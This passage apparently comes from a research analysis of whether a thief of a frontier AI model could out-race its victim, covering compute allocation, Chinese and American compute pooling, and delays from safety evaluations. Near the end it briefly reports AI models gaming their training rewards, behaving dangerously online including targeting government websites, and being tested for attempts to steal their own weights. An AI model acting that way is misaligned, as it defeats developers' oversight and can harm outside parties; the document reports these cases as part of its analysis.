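| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $2 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | about $6 billion | under $3 billion | about two-thirds |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

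Part of the apparent rise in Anthropic's research share may come from differences in accounting. On these figures, serving customers cost Anthropic 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 but less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026. Cheaper inference could explain some of that fall, but the two figures come from different records and probably count different costs.

The figures also can't show how many chips each activity used, since a dollar buys more computing power under a long contract than under a short one. The research figures include a good deal of inference run by the developers' own staff.

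### How Epoch AI counts the chips

The developers' totals given earlier come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates them mainly from electricity figures. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts with the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed and assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at about that time. It then divides the power among those chips and converts them into H100 equivalents. The estimate has a wide range to allow for unknowns, such as whether OpenAI's figure includes power for cooling and how long a chip takes to go from sale to use.

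As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's cloud spending by the rental price of an H100. This gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000, so the estimates are less reliable than the close match for 2025 suggests.

Anthropic's total is harder to estimate. The main evidence is an OpenAI memo to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even smaller total. Among other possible explanations, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips.

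The published totals combine research and customer use, so estimating research compute requires applying the spending split to the chip count. On the 2025 figures, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and Anthropic about 720,000. OpenAI therefore had about 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, compared with 1.5 times as much compute in total. If OpenAI had stolen Anthropic's model, serving its larger customer base would have used up more than half of its advantage in chips.

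### Rationing customers in an emergency

A victim that learned of a theft could move chips from serving customers to research. In the example at the start of this section, halving customer use would give the victim four times the thief's research compute, and ending it would restore the full fivefold advantage. The thief's gain therefore depends partly on the victim not knowing about the theft, or not considering the race urgent enough to give up sales.

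Developers already choose between customers and research. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. In an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that the company could earn billions of dollars more by selling the computing power its own staff used. Anthropic was thus giving up this revenue to speed up its work.

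Automating research should make it easier for the victim to switch chips from serving customers to research. Those chips may be spread over many sites and poorly suited to a large training run, but the victim could use them to run more copies of its automated researcher.

Some chips would be harder to move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and in 2025 this probably used about a tenth of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic may not control those chips closely enough to assign them to research. If it doesn't, it could have raised its research share in 2025 from 60 percent to at most about 90 percent. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, but Epoch AI's total for OpenAI probably leaves those chips out.

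Contracts seem to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. That is less than Anthropic earned in the previous three months. Usage fees brought in 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions brought in the rest.

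But customers who pay by use can also leave easily. A company that has built its software around Claude could move to OpenAI or Google within weeks and might never come back. Anthropic could limit the damage by cutting its smallest customers first. About 40 million of them provide 26 percent of its revenue. If they use a similar share of the computing power that goes to customers, dropping them would raise the share of Anthropic's computing power that goes to research from about 67 to 75 percent.

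Investors might object to larger cuts. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that a listing will force Anthropic to choose between its plans for new technology and results for shareholders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan centered on AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI. Shareholders who accept that reasoning might tolerate a few months of lost sales if they believed a rival was about to take the lead.

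### Revenue and the next generation of chips

Customers also pay for the victim's future chips. Anthropic's November filing, which added third-quarter results, shows how much the company depends on its customers. In those three months it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, on computing power and infrastructure (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

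Anthropic has promised to spend far more, about $895 billion in total, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Between those dates, payments will average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it can't pay for the chips it has ordered unless its sales keep growing or investors and lenders make up the difference.

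Anthropic could survive a short interruption, though. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its expenses other than computing power, excluding the donation charges, were running at roughly $23 billion a year. Anthropic could therefore pay all its bills for more than a year with no revenue, as long as its lenders did not withdraw the credit.

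Losing revenue would also take time to reduce the victim's supply of chips. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it (Deutscher 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). If it stopped serving customers today, it would still receive most of next year's chips. A victim eight months from the finish line could stop serving customers and finish before the lost revenue did much harm.

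In a longer race, serving customers may be the better strategy. According to Epoch AI's overview *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Suppose a thief and its victim start with equal chips, and the victim uses 40 percent of its computing power to serve customers while the thief uses all of its own for research. The thief then starts with 1.67 times as much research compute. If customers' payments let the victim triple its chips each year while the thief only doubles its own, the victim catches up in about 15 months and has more research compute after that, even while serving customers.

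Developers can also pay for chips with loans and investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. But lenders and investors provide money largely because they expect future revenue, so a developer that abandoned its customers would probably find it harder to raise. A state could pay from taxes. China's main difficulty is getting chips, so its lack of AI revenue matters less than it would for an American company that could buy more hardware if it had the money.

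### What customers teach the developer

Customers also give a developer information. They bring tasks that its staff would not have thought of, and their complaints and corrections show where a model fails. A software agent gets especially useful feedback, because the customer's tests show whether its code works. A thief without customers would have to invent such tasks or pay people to write them.

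It is uncertain how much this information would help an automated researcher. Its most relevant tasks are AI experiments, which take place inside the company. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about once a month, measured at customer prices. The company is therefore getting a rapidly growing supply of examples from its own staff. The thief would get similar examples from using the stolen model. Customer feedback seems more important for building a product people will pay for than for winning a short research race.

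Selling access also lets rivals distil the victim's models. If the victim stopped selling access to its best model, it would free chips for research and stop rivals from distilling that model. It would also lose customers' feedback, but it could keep a small group of trusted customers whose work was especially informative.

### Thieves with users of their own

A real thief would probably have customers too. MiniMax, one of the two Chinese companies in the table, spent 21 percent of its computing budget on serving customers in the first nine months of 2025. If MiniMax had as many chips as a victim that used 60 percent of its compute for research, it would have 1.31 times the victim's research compute, whereas a thief with no customers would have 1.67 times. Z.ai spent only 5 percent on customers in the first half of 2025, so it would have had nearly the full advantage.

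These two companies are small, and their users may now take a larger share of their computing power. In the period covered, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million. Larger companies such as Alibaba also run cloud businesses for outside customers. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would lose less money than an American developer by turning customers away.

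Some Chinese developers have another way to reduce the computing power they use to serve customers. When a company publishes a model's weights, other firms can run the model for users on their own chips. Sacra reports that American providers offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 this way. Moonshot earns less than it would from serving those users itself, but keeps more of its scarce computing power for research.

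### How much this adds to the thief's speed

Serving fewer customers multiplies the thief's relative speed by the ratio of its research share to the victim's, raised to the power a. The table shows this multiplier for values of a from 0.5 to 1, using the latest available split of computing power for each American company.

| Thief's spending on customers | Victim with Anthropic's 2026 split | Victim with OpenAI's 2025 split |
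|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| 5 percent, like Z.ai | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| 21 percent, like MiniMax | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

A thief with a fifth of OpenAI's chips and no customers would have an r of 0.40 to 0.63, compared with 0.20 to 0.45 if OpenAI had no customers either. It would still fall behind, but more slowly. A thief would need more than half of OpenAI's total computing power, or more than about two-thirds of Anthropic's, for this route alone to make it faster. A few American rivals meet that condition, but they have many customers of their own. China as a whole might meet it, since its total may be about two-thirds of OpenAI's, but only if one project could use nearly all the country's chips.

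The trend in the share of computing power that developers devote to research varies by company. OpenAI's research share fell from about 74 percent in 2024 to about half in 2025. It may have stayed near half in 2026, because the company planned to triple its spending on computing power while its revenue also roughly tripled. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. If inference has become cheaper relative to the prices OpenAI charges, its research share has risen.

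The share of Anthropic's computing power that goes to research seems to have risen in early 2026, but it is unclear how it changed after that. The company's spending on computing power grew by more than 75 percent between the second and third quarters, while its revenue grew by 47 percent. Extra research could explain the difference, but so could the high price of chips rented at short notice.

Over the next few years, the share of computing power that developers spend on research will probably rise, because better automated researchers make each chip more valuable inside the company. At a research share of 80 percent, a thief with no customers would gain at most a factor of 1.25 in research computing power. The advantage of having no customers would then be smallest near the end of the race, when the thief has the least time to catch up. A government could reverse the trend. IFP proposes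 that if automated research crosses a threshold of serious risk, developers should have incentives to move computing power from that research to safety work or to serving customers. A thief that ignored such a policy would gain research speed relative to its victim.

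## Pooling a country's computing power in one project

No Chinese company has nearly as much computing power as OpenAI, but on a generous estimate, all of China's chips together have about two-thirds as much. If the Chinese government had a stolen automated researcher, it could order companies to hand over their chips, best staff and data to a single project. Because the project would have no customers to serve, it could end up with more research compute than OpenAI.

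For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about a possible American national project. National security professionals among them saw a real possibility that China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, and have its "national champions" finish the work. But if several champions each got a copy, each would have only a fraction of China's chips and would progress more slowly than OpenAI, so they would have to pool their chips to overtake it.

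### The power to take chips

Chinese law already allows this in an emergency. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), in China Daily's English text, lets the state requisition or expropriate equipment and facilities for defence mobilisation, with fair compensation. A revised mobilisation law that took effect on 1 October 2026 explicitly covers AI and allows mobilisation to protect China's "development interests", according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026). Once the government declares mobilisation, it can requisition almost any civilian property.

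Datenna sells checks on Chinese companies' ties to the state, so it has a reason to stress the law's reach, but other accounts also describe broad powers. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that the revision lets the state expropriate property, while the old version only allowed requisition. Companies that refuse or delay could face fines, according to Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, found that under the draft, companies' duties to stockpile and supply goods would also cover data and software.

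Declaring mobilisation would alarm foreign governments and draw attention to a project meant to be secret. Beijing could probably pool computing power without it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists quieter tools, including licences, state purchasing, control over who gets computing power, and informal instructions. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, officials choose a single developer and help "persuade" the others to sign over their computing power. The others comply because they remember how Beijing punished the technology companies Ant Group and DiDi.

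Chips abroad are harder for Beijing to take over. It can tell a Chinese company to transfer its rental contract, but the foreign owner can still switch the machines off. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) heard at a Shanghai AI conference in July that Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on recent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Beijing therefore has the least control over the chips best suited to a large training run.

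### Linking distant data centres

The Chinese government has a good idea of where the chips inside China are. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory, said in July that a single database, updated in real time, listed about 70 percent of the country's computing resources, according to *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). By September the industry ministry had announced nationwide monitoring, as China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports.

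Using the chips together is much harder. Gao expects coordination within companies, or between a few cooperating ones, in the next five years, and says moving work freely among providers could take one or two decades. But he is describing a public utility that serves many customers at once. A state project could take over whole data centres and give each one a single job, which needs much simpler software.

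A large training run is the most demanding job. The chips process different data or different parts of the model, and they must constantly exchange results to keep their copies consistent. According to *Agora* (2026), such runs normally rely on very fast links, identical chips, and one stable owner. A government could put the chips under a single owner by decree, but it could not make them identical, and fast links would take money and time.

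Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that the simplest method would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over ordinary internet connections. Training is far more practical over dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network. Each round of calculation would take about five seconds, and exchanging the results would take less than a quarter of a second. These exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. The plan assumes identical, modern Nvidia servers at every site.

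Actual runs across distant sites have been smaller. Nvidia tested a similar approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each region worked for longer between exchanges of results, and training went more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods over the same distance. In Google's tests, models trained this way scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for conventional training. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and the method is still unproven at that size.

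China may already have some of the necessary network. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post that relays Chinese media, describes a system opened in December 2025 that links data centres across 2,000 kilometres. The system reportedly achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the system was computing. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports more than 70 high-capacity connections between computing hubs and other important regions.

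Experience with China's western data centres is less promising. Since the early 2020s, the government has encouraged companies to build them where electricity is cheap and send work there from the crowded east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* reports that some of these centres use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. Local officials competed for projects without considering demand enough, and remote sites lacked fibre, skilled staff and compatible chips.

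The state could use idle machines for a pooled project without displacing existing users. One of the main reasons the machines are idle is that their distance from users in Shanghai delays answers, but this delay would hardly matter to an automated researcher working on its own. The project would still face shortages of fibre and skilled operators.

### Chips of different makes

Chip counts also overstate what a mixed pool can do. In an example from *MemX* (2026), one maker's chip was rated 1.17 times as fast as another's but did about 1.9 times as much work in training, because its software was more mature and its basic operations ran more efficiently. Relative to the better chip, the weaker one delivered about 38 percent less than its rating implied.

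Getting the two kinds of chip to work on one model is a further problem. Chips in a training run have to combine their results, and *HetCCL* (2026) explains that different makers' chips are programmed differently, which makes it hard to write one program that does this efficiently on all of them. According to *MindVL* (2025), training software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, can't run directly on Huawei's Ascend chips, and simple conversions are expensive and slow. Google did mix two generations of chips in one run without losing quality, but both were its own.

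The stolen model could help convert software from one chip to another, because this is well-defined work with a measurable result, and current models are already very good at that sort of engineering. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks Chinese products are rapidly eroding Nvidia's software advantage anyway, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. But better software won't make the chips themselves faster, and Liang equates four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip.

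### Work that can be spread out

Most AI research doesn't need every chip to work on the same model. In 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Epoch AI notes that generating training data and letting a model practise on problems are easier to divide among sites than the first stage of training. Automated researchers are even easier to divide, because although each copy of a large model needs a group of chips with very fast links, different copies can run in different provinces.

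A sensible project would therefore use different chips for different work instead of merging them. It could keep the best Nvidia clusters for large training runs and use Huawei chips to run AI researchers and small experiments. This would avoid most of the problems of mixing hardware. The project's largest experiment would still have to fit on one cluster or a few well-connected ones, which is a serious drawback if the most valuable discoveries come from large experiments.

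Leaving the chips where they are also solves the power problem, because the existing sites already have electricity. A single site for all the chips would need more than 5 gigawatts, even if they were as efficient as OpenAI's, and China would have to build it first. A project spread across existing sites is harder to sabotage than one large campus like the one in *AI 2027*.

The table shows how much research compute various pools would have. It uses the rough totals for the end of 2026, which are 7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and 4.6 million for China, including 1 million in rented data centres abroad. The loss of a fifth assumes that half the chips in China are Chinese-made and that these fall short of their ratings by as much as the weaker chip in *MemX*.

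| Chips in the project | Compared with OpenAI, half of whose chips serve customers | Compared with OpenAI with no customers |
|---|---|---|
| All of China's, including those rented abroad | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| All those inside China | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| All those inside China, less a fifth for mixed hardware | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Half of those inside China, less a fifth | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Only a nearly complete pool would have more research compute than OpenAI, and only while OpenAI kept using part of its own compute to serve customers. Even the largest pool would move 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as OpenAI, for an exponent between 0.5 and 1. The totals may also overstate China's computing power. Liang told investors in May that China had 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. If that is still true, every figure in the table should be about 40 percent lower.

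### Staff and secrecy

Today's models still need experts to choose their goals and check their findings, and one of ChinaTalk's writers points out that China has few star researchers. A model that could do research without direction would make this shortage less serious. These researchers form a close circle, and many have worked abroad, so the security services might distrust them. In ChinaTalk's scenario, researchers on the government's side of the company go through strict vetting and give up their passports.

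The same writer thinks a secret model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories of China's Cold War weapons programmes. This is true of a small project, since satellites can see a data centre but not which chips it contains or how busy they are. Taking most of the country's chips would be much more conspicuous, because companies would have to turn customers away. Xinhua reported that Chinese models had ranked first by usage for 15 consecutive weeks on platforms that mainly serve users outside China. If several of those models became slow or unavailable in the same month, foreign customers and American intelligence would notice.

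The Chinese government could limit the damage by starting with idle chips and new deliveries. This would make the project harder to detect, but it would begin with far less than the whole country's computing power.

### Whether Beijing wants a single project

China currently plans to pool computing power, but mostly to save money and avoid waste. Its five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes a national computing network. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer, a consultant, explains that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres because American export controls have made chips scarce. Another contributor finds that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical approaches, which is hard to reconcile with absorbing them into a state project.

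The network also depends on private money. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports an official forecast of about $589 billion in new investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres that would use mostly Chinese chips. Companies would be less willing to buy chips if they expected the state to seize them. The lost investment might not matter to a government that expected the race to end within a year, but it would matter in a longer race.

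Beijing's policy on the models themselves has been fairly relaxed. Cheung and Wang expect it to adopt three levels of control: free release of ordinary models, security reviews for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. In July these controls were still mainly a proposal among legal scholars, although the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits. Developers told Graylin that they felt no pressure to stop publishing weights, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July. If the government were preparing to bring the country's best AI into a single project, it would probably not let companies publish the weights.

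Some observers still see a move towards state control. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is mobilising state bodies, elite laboratories and companies together to develop artificial general intelligence. Harris and Harris thought Chinese infrastructure spending could be the first step towards a national superintelligence project. The state has also bought part of DeepSeek. But *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (Zhang, 2026) calls it naive to see the purchase only as support for a national champion, since it also ties DeepSeek's work more closely to Chinese chipmakers and other suppliers.

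Sceptics doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines than about reaching AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case but names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that AI has no clear finish line, so a brief lead would not be decisive.

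The sceptics seem right about what Beijing wants now. Their evidence is a weaker guide to what it would want after a theft, because Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital. A country without enough chips and capital to race for superintelligence has good reason to emphasise adoption.

### What a theft might change

*The Cairo Review* lists several conditions under which Beijing might take tighter control of AI companies. One is evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. A stolen automated researcher would be unusually good evidence that the threshold had been crossed, since officials could run it themselves. If a state intelligence service stole the model, the government would control it from the start and would have to decide which companies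 to trust with it.

Officials might still use the pooled computing power for something other than research. The security services would probably want it for hacking, which would leave fewer chips for research. ChinaTalk also describes a scenario in which officials keep evaluating a powerful model because nobody wants responsibility for what happens after its release. The leaders would also have to believe that automated research could decide the contest, which many experts outside China doubt too.

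Four ChinaTalk writers gave estimates of 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent for the chance that Beijing would keep a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos for itself and make the model's developer the national champion. These estimates are for a model built in China. A theft would give Beijing stronger reasons for secrecy, so the chance after a theft should be higher. But Beijing seems more likely to choose an intermediate arrangement than a full merger. It could give one or two trusted companies the model and first claim on state-controlled chips, and leave the others in business. Based on the figures in the table, such a project would have much less computing power than OpenAI uses for research.

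### The cost of merging rivals

A merger would end much duplicated work. If five equal companies are each training similar models, combining their chips would give one project five times the computing power any of them had, and it would move 2.2 to 5 times as fast as each did alone. The country as a whole would gain less, because Chinese companies already learn from one another's published models.

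Competition also has benefits that a single project might lose. Five companies can try five approaches, and a mistaken idea at one doesn't hold back the rest. *The Cairo Review* warns that a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers, work more slowly and start to be judged on whether it pleases officials instead of on its results. One ChinaTalk writer thinks Xi Jinping learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't reliably produce frontier breakthroughs. Copies of an automated researcher won't resign, and a single project could assign them to rival approaches. These disadvantages should therefore shrink as automation advances, though the people who control the chips would still have reasons to quarrel.

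No government has forcibly merged several leading AI companies, so the length of the disruption is a guess. Even a short one would make it much harder for the thief to catch up. In the earlier example, a thief two months behind a victim eight months from finishing had to be more than 1.25 times as fast. If the merger takes three months and the thief works at half the victim's speed during that time, the gap grows to 3.5 months. The victim is then only five months from finishing, so the thief has to be more than 1.7 times as fast from then on. If the thief's work stops entirely during the merger, it has to be more than twice as fast.

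None of the pools in the table would be that fast. With every Chinese chip, the project would need another 11 to 24 months after such a merger to catch up with OpenAI, assuming that OpenAI's chip supply grew no faster than China's. The state could lose less time by letting one company start work at once and adding other companies' chips as they became available. It could also prepare the merger before the theft, so the national database and the new mobilisation law matter more than their present uses suggest.

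### An American pool

The victim's government could respond by pooling its own country's computing power, and it would have far more chips to draw on. Harris and Harris report that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. They discuss several ways to organise a national effort, from government contracts to outright nationalisation.

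The US government's most obvious legal tool for pooling computing power is the Defense Production Act, which the President invokes in *AI 2027*. *The Cairo Review* notes that the Biden administration used it in 2023 only to make developers report on powerful models and large computing clusters. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. A much milder executive order of June 2026 rejected compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary process that gives the government access to new models for 30 days before release.

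A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, competition law and constitutional rights that courts could not settle quickly. According to *The Cairo Review*, Washington is more likely to increase its control in stages, with a late stage that includes directing how companies allocate computing power. This would be enough for counter-pooling, because the government could order cloud companies to give OpenAI more chips while leaving OpenAI in private hands. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a few orders would cover most of it. China's chips are spread among many more sites and owners.

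Pooling would multiply the thief's computing power by slightly more than the developer's, but the thief would start from a much lower base. If the Chinese company that received the stolen model had a fifth of China's chips, pooling all of them would multiply its computing power by five. OpenAI has roughly an eighth of the world's AI chips, and giving it half of America's would multiply its computing power by nearly four. If America has ten times China's computing power, OpenAI would then have five times as much as the whole Chinese project, which would move at 0.2 to 0.45 times OpenAI's speed.

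A much smaller response would also work. OpenAI and Anthropic are forecast to have similar amounts of electrical power at the end of 2026. If their chips are about equally efficient, the two companies could combine their research and have about 8 million H100 equivalents for it while still serving all their customers. China's largest possible pool would have 56 percent as many.

Security is the main weakness of an American pool. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that a properly secure project would need new data centres and equipment that take years to produce. A project assembled in weeks would have to use existing sites and staff. It would also bring several companies' secrets together, so one well-placed spy could pass on far more than before. Pooling might restore Washington's advantage in chips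 but also give the thief the continuing access that makes overtaking easier.

An American project could also prompt China to start one. *The Cairo Review* argues that each government tends to see the other's growing control over AI companies as a military programme. Beijing has not yet tried to merge its developers, but it might start if Washington announced that it was merging its own. But if Washington waited for clear evidence of a Chinese project, a secret one could already have been running for months before the American project received its first chips.

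## Time saved by skipping evaluations, alignment work and staged release

A thief could also gain speed by skipping safety work that its victim does. Aschenbrenner thought China's lower caution might help it win, but he did not estimate the size of the advantage. That depends partly on how much safety work the victim does, but more on whether the work delays research.

Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. Alignment work is research and training that aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few trusted organisations before the public, and adds filters that block dangerous requests.

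Evaluations, alignment work and staged release take computing power, staff and time in different proportions. Evaluations need few chips compared with training, though waiting for the results may delay a model. Alignment research competes with other research for chips and skilled people, but most of it can be done at the same time. Staged release mainly takes time and reduces sales, and running the filters uses some chips.

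### Delays to release and delays to research

A developer can delay a model's public release for months without slowing its own research, as long as its researchers are already using the model. Skipping a step therefore helps a thief catch up only if that step delays the developer's training or its staff's access to a new model.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in 2026 shows how different these delays can be. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, Anthropic held back an early version for a 24-hour review, then opened it to staff on 24 February. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company then gave outside access only to a few partners, for cyber defence. The public first got a model of that class on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with extra safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude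 Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic's staff also had Fable 5.2 before its release in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the model helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Releasing a model late costs the developer sales, but it also delays distillation by rivals and leaves more chips for research.

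Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several steps that affected training. Most concern reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises on tasks and earns rewards for good results. The table compares these steps with measures that affected only outsiders.

| Step taken by Anthropic in 2026 | What it held up | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners | Public access to a model of its class | 15 weeks from the start of staff use |
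| Sending some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model | Those customers' requests | Under 5 percent of sessions |
| Reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment | Staff use | 24 hours |
| Undoing part of Mythos Preview's training | Training | 3 days |
| Freezing changes to practice tasks | Improvements to training | About a month |
| Pausing higher-risk practice tasks | Part of training | Several weeks |

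The longer internal delays probably delayed research by less than their full length. During the freeze, Anthropic could presumably keep training with the tasks it had, and its researchers could work on data, model design and earlier stages of training. The clearest loss is the three days of training that the company discarded after the model began gaming its rewards, which is 2.5 percent of a four-month development period.

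The effect of diverting staff is harder to judge. In the spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which delayed new features rather than research. Some researchers also temporarily left the main training teams to work on safeguards and security. This must have slowed research somewhat, but Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved. Part of the work was meant to prevent theft of the weights, and a thief would need similar protection against spies and sabotage.

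Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations in October after its models behaved dangerously, including by targeting government websites, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The restriction makes it harder to measure how well a new model works online, but it should have little effect on the pace of AI research, because most experiments run on the company's own machines and don't need the open web.

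These delays are short partly because the precautions were limited. During the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran about a dozen checks at once. For example, staff replayed a week of real coding requests under monitoring, and security specialists tested whether the model would try to steal its own weights. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model widely. Anthropic later concluded that it had not tested the model enough on long tasks, the kind it was most concerned about. A review that could catch such behaviour would probably take much longer than a day, so a thief who skipped this step would gain more time on a more careful developer.

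### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2025 that safety laws would cost an American developer no more than a thousandth of what it spends to train a model like GPT-6. The laws he considered were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic dangers. He put the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test models at $5 million and $15 million, allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, and compared that with a training cost of at least $25 billion.

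People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost of safety rules would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested raising the estimate tenfold, to 1 percent of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and devices that verify chips' locations. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large after paying these costs. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, the 2 percent would shorten the lead by only three to six days.

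This persuasively answers the fear that such laws would make America lose the race. Alexander considers that his estimate might be too low by a factor of ten, and that ten such costs might accumulate. Ten costs of 10 percent each would double the price of training and cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold, which is still large.

But the estimate covers only the costs that laws add, while a thief could also skip the safety work its victim does voluntarily. It also expresses delay as a percentage of cost, although a company can't necessarily make up a lost month by spending more. If losing 2 percent of its computing power delays a company by less than a week, any rule that stopped research for longer than a week would reduce its lead by more than all the costs in Alexander's calculation. And the laws he considered are much milder than the measures researchers have proposed for automated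 AI research.

### Computing power for safety

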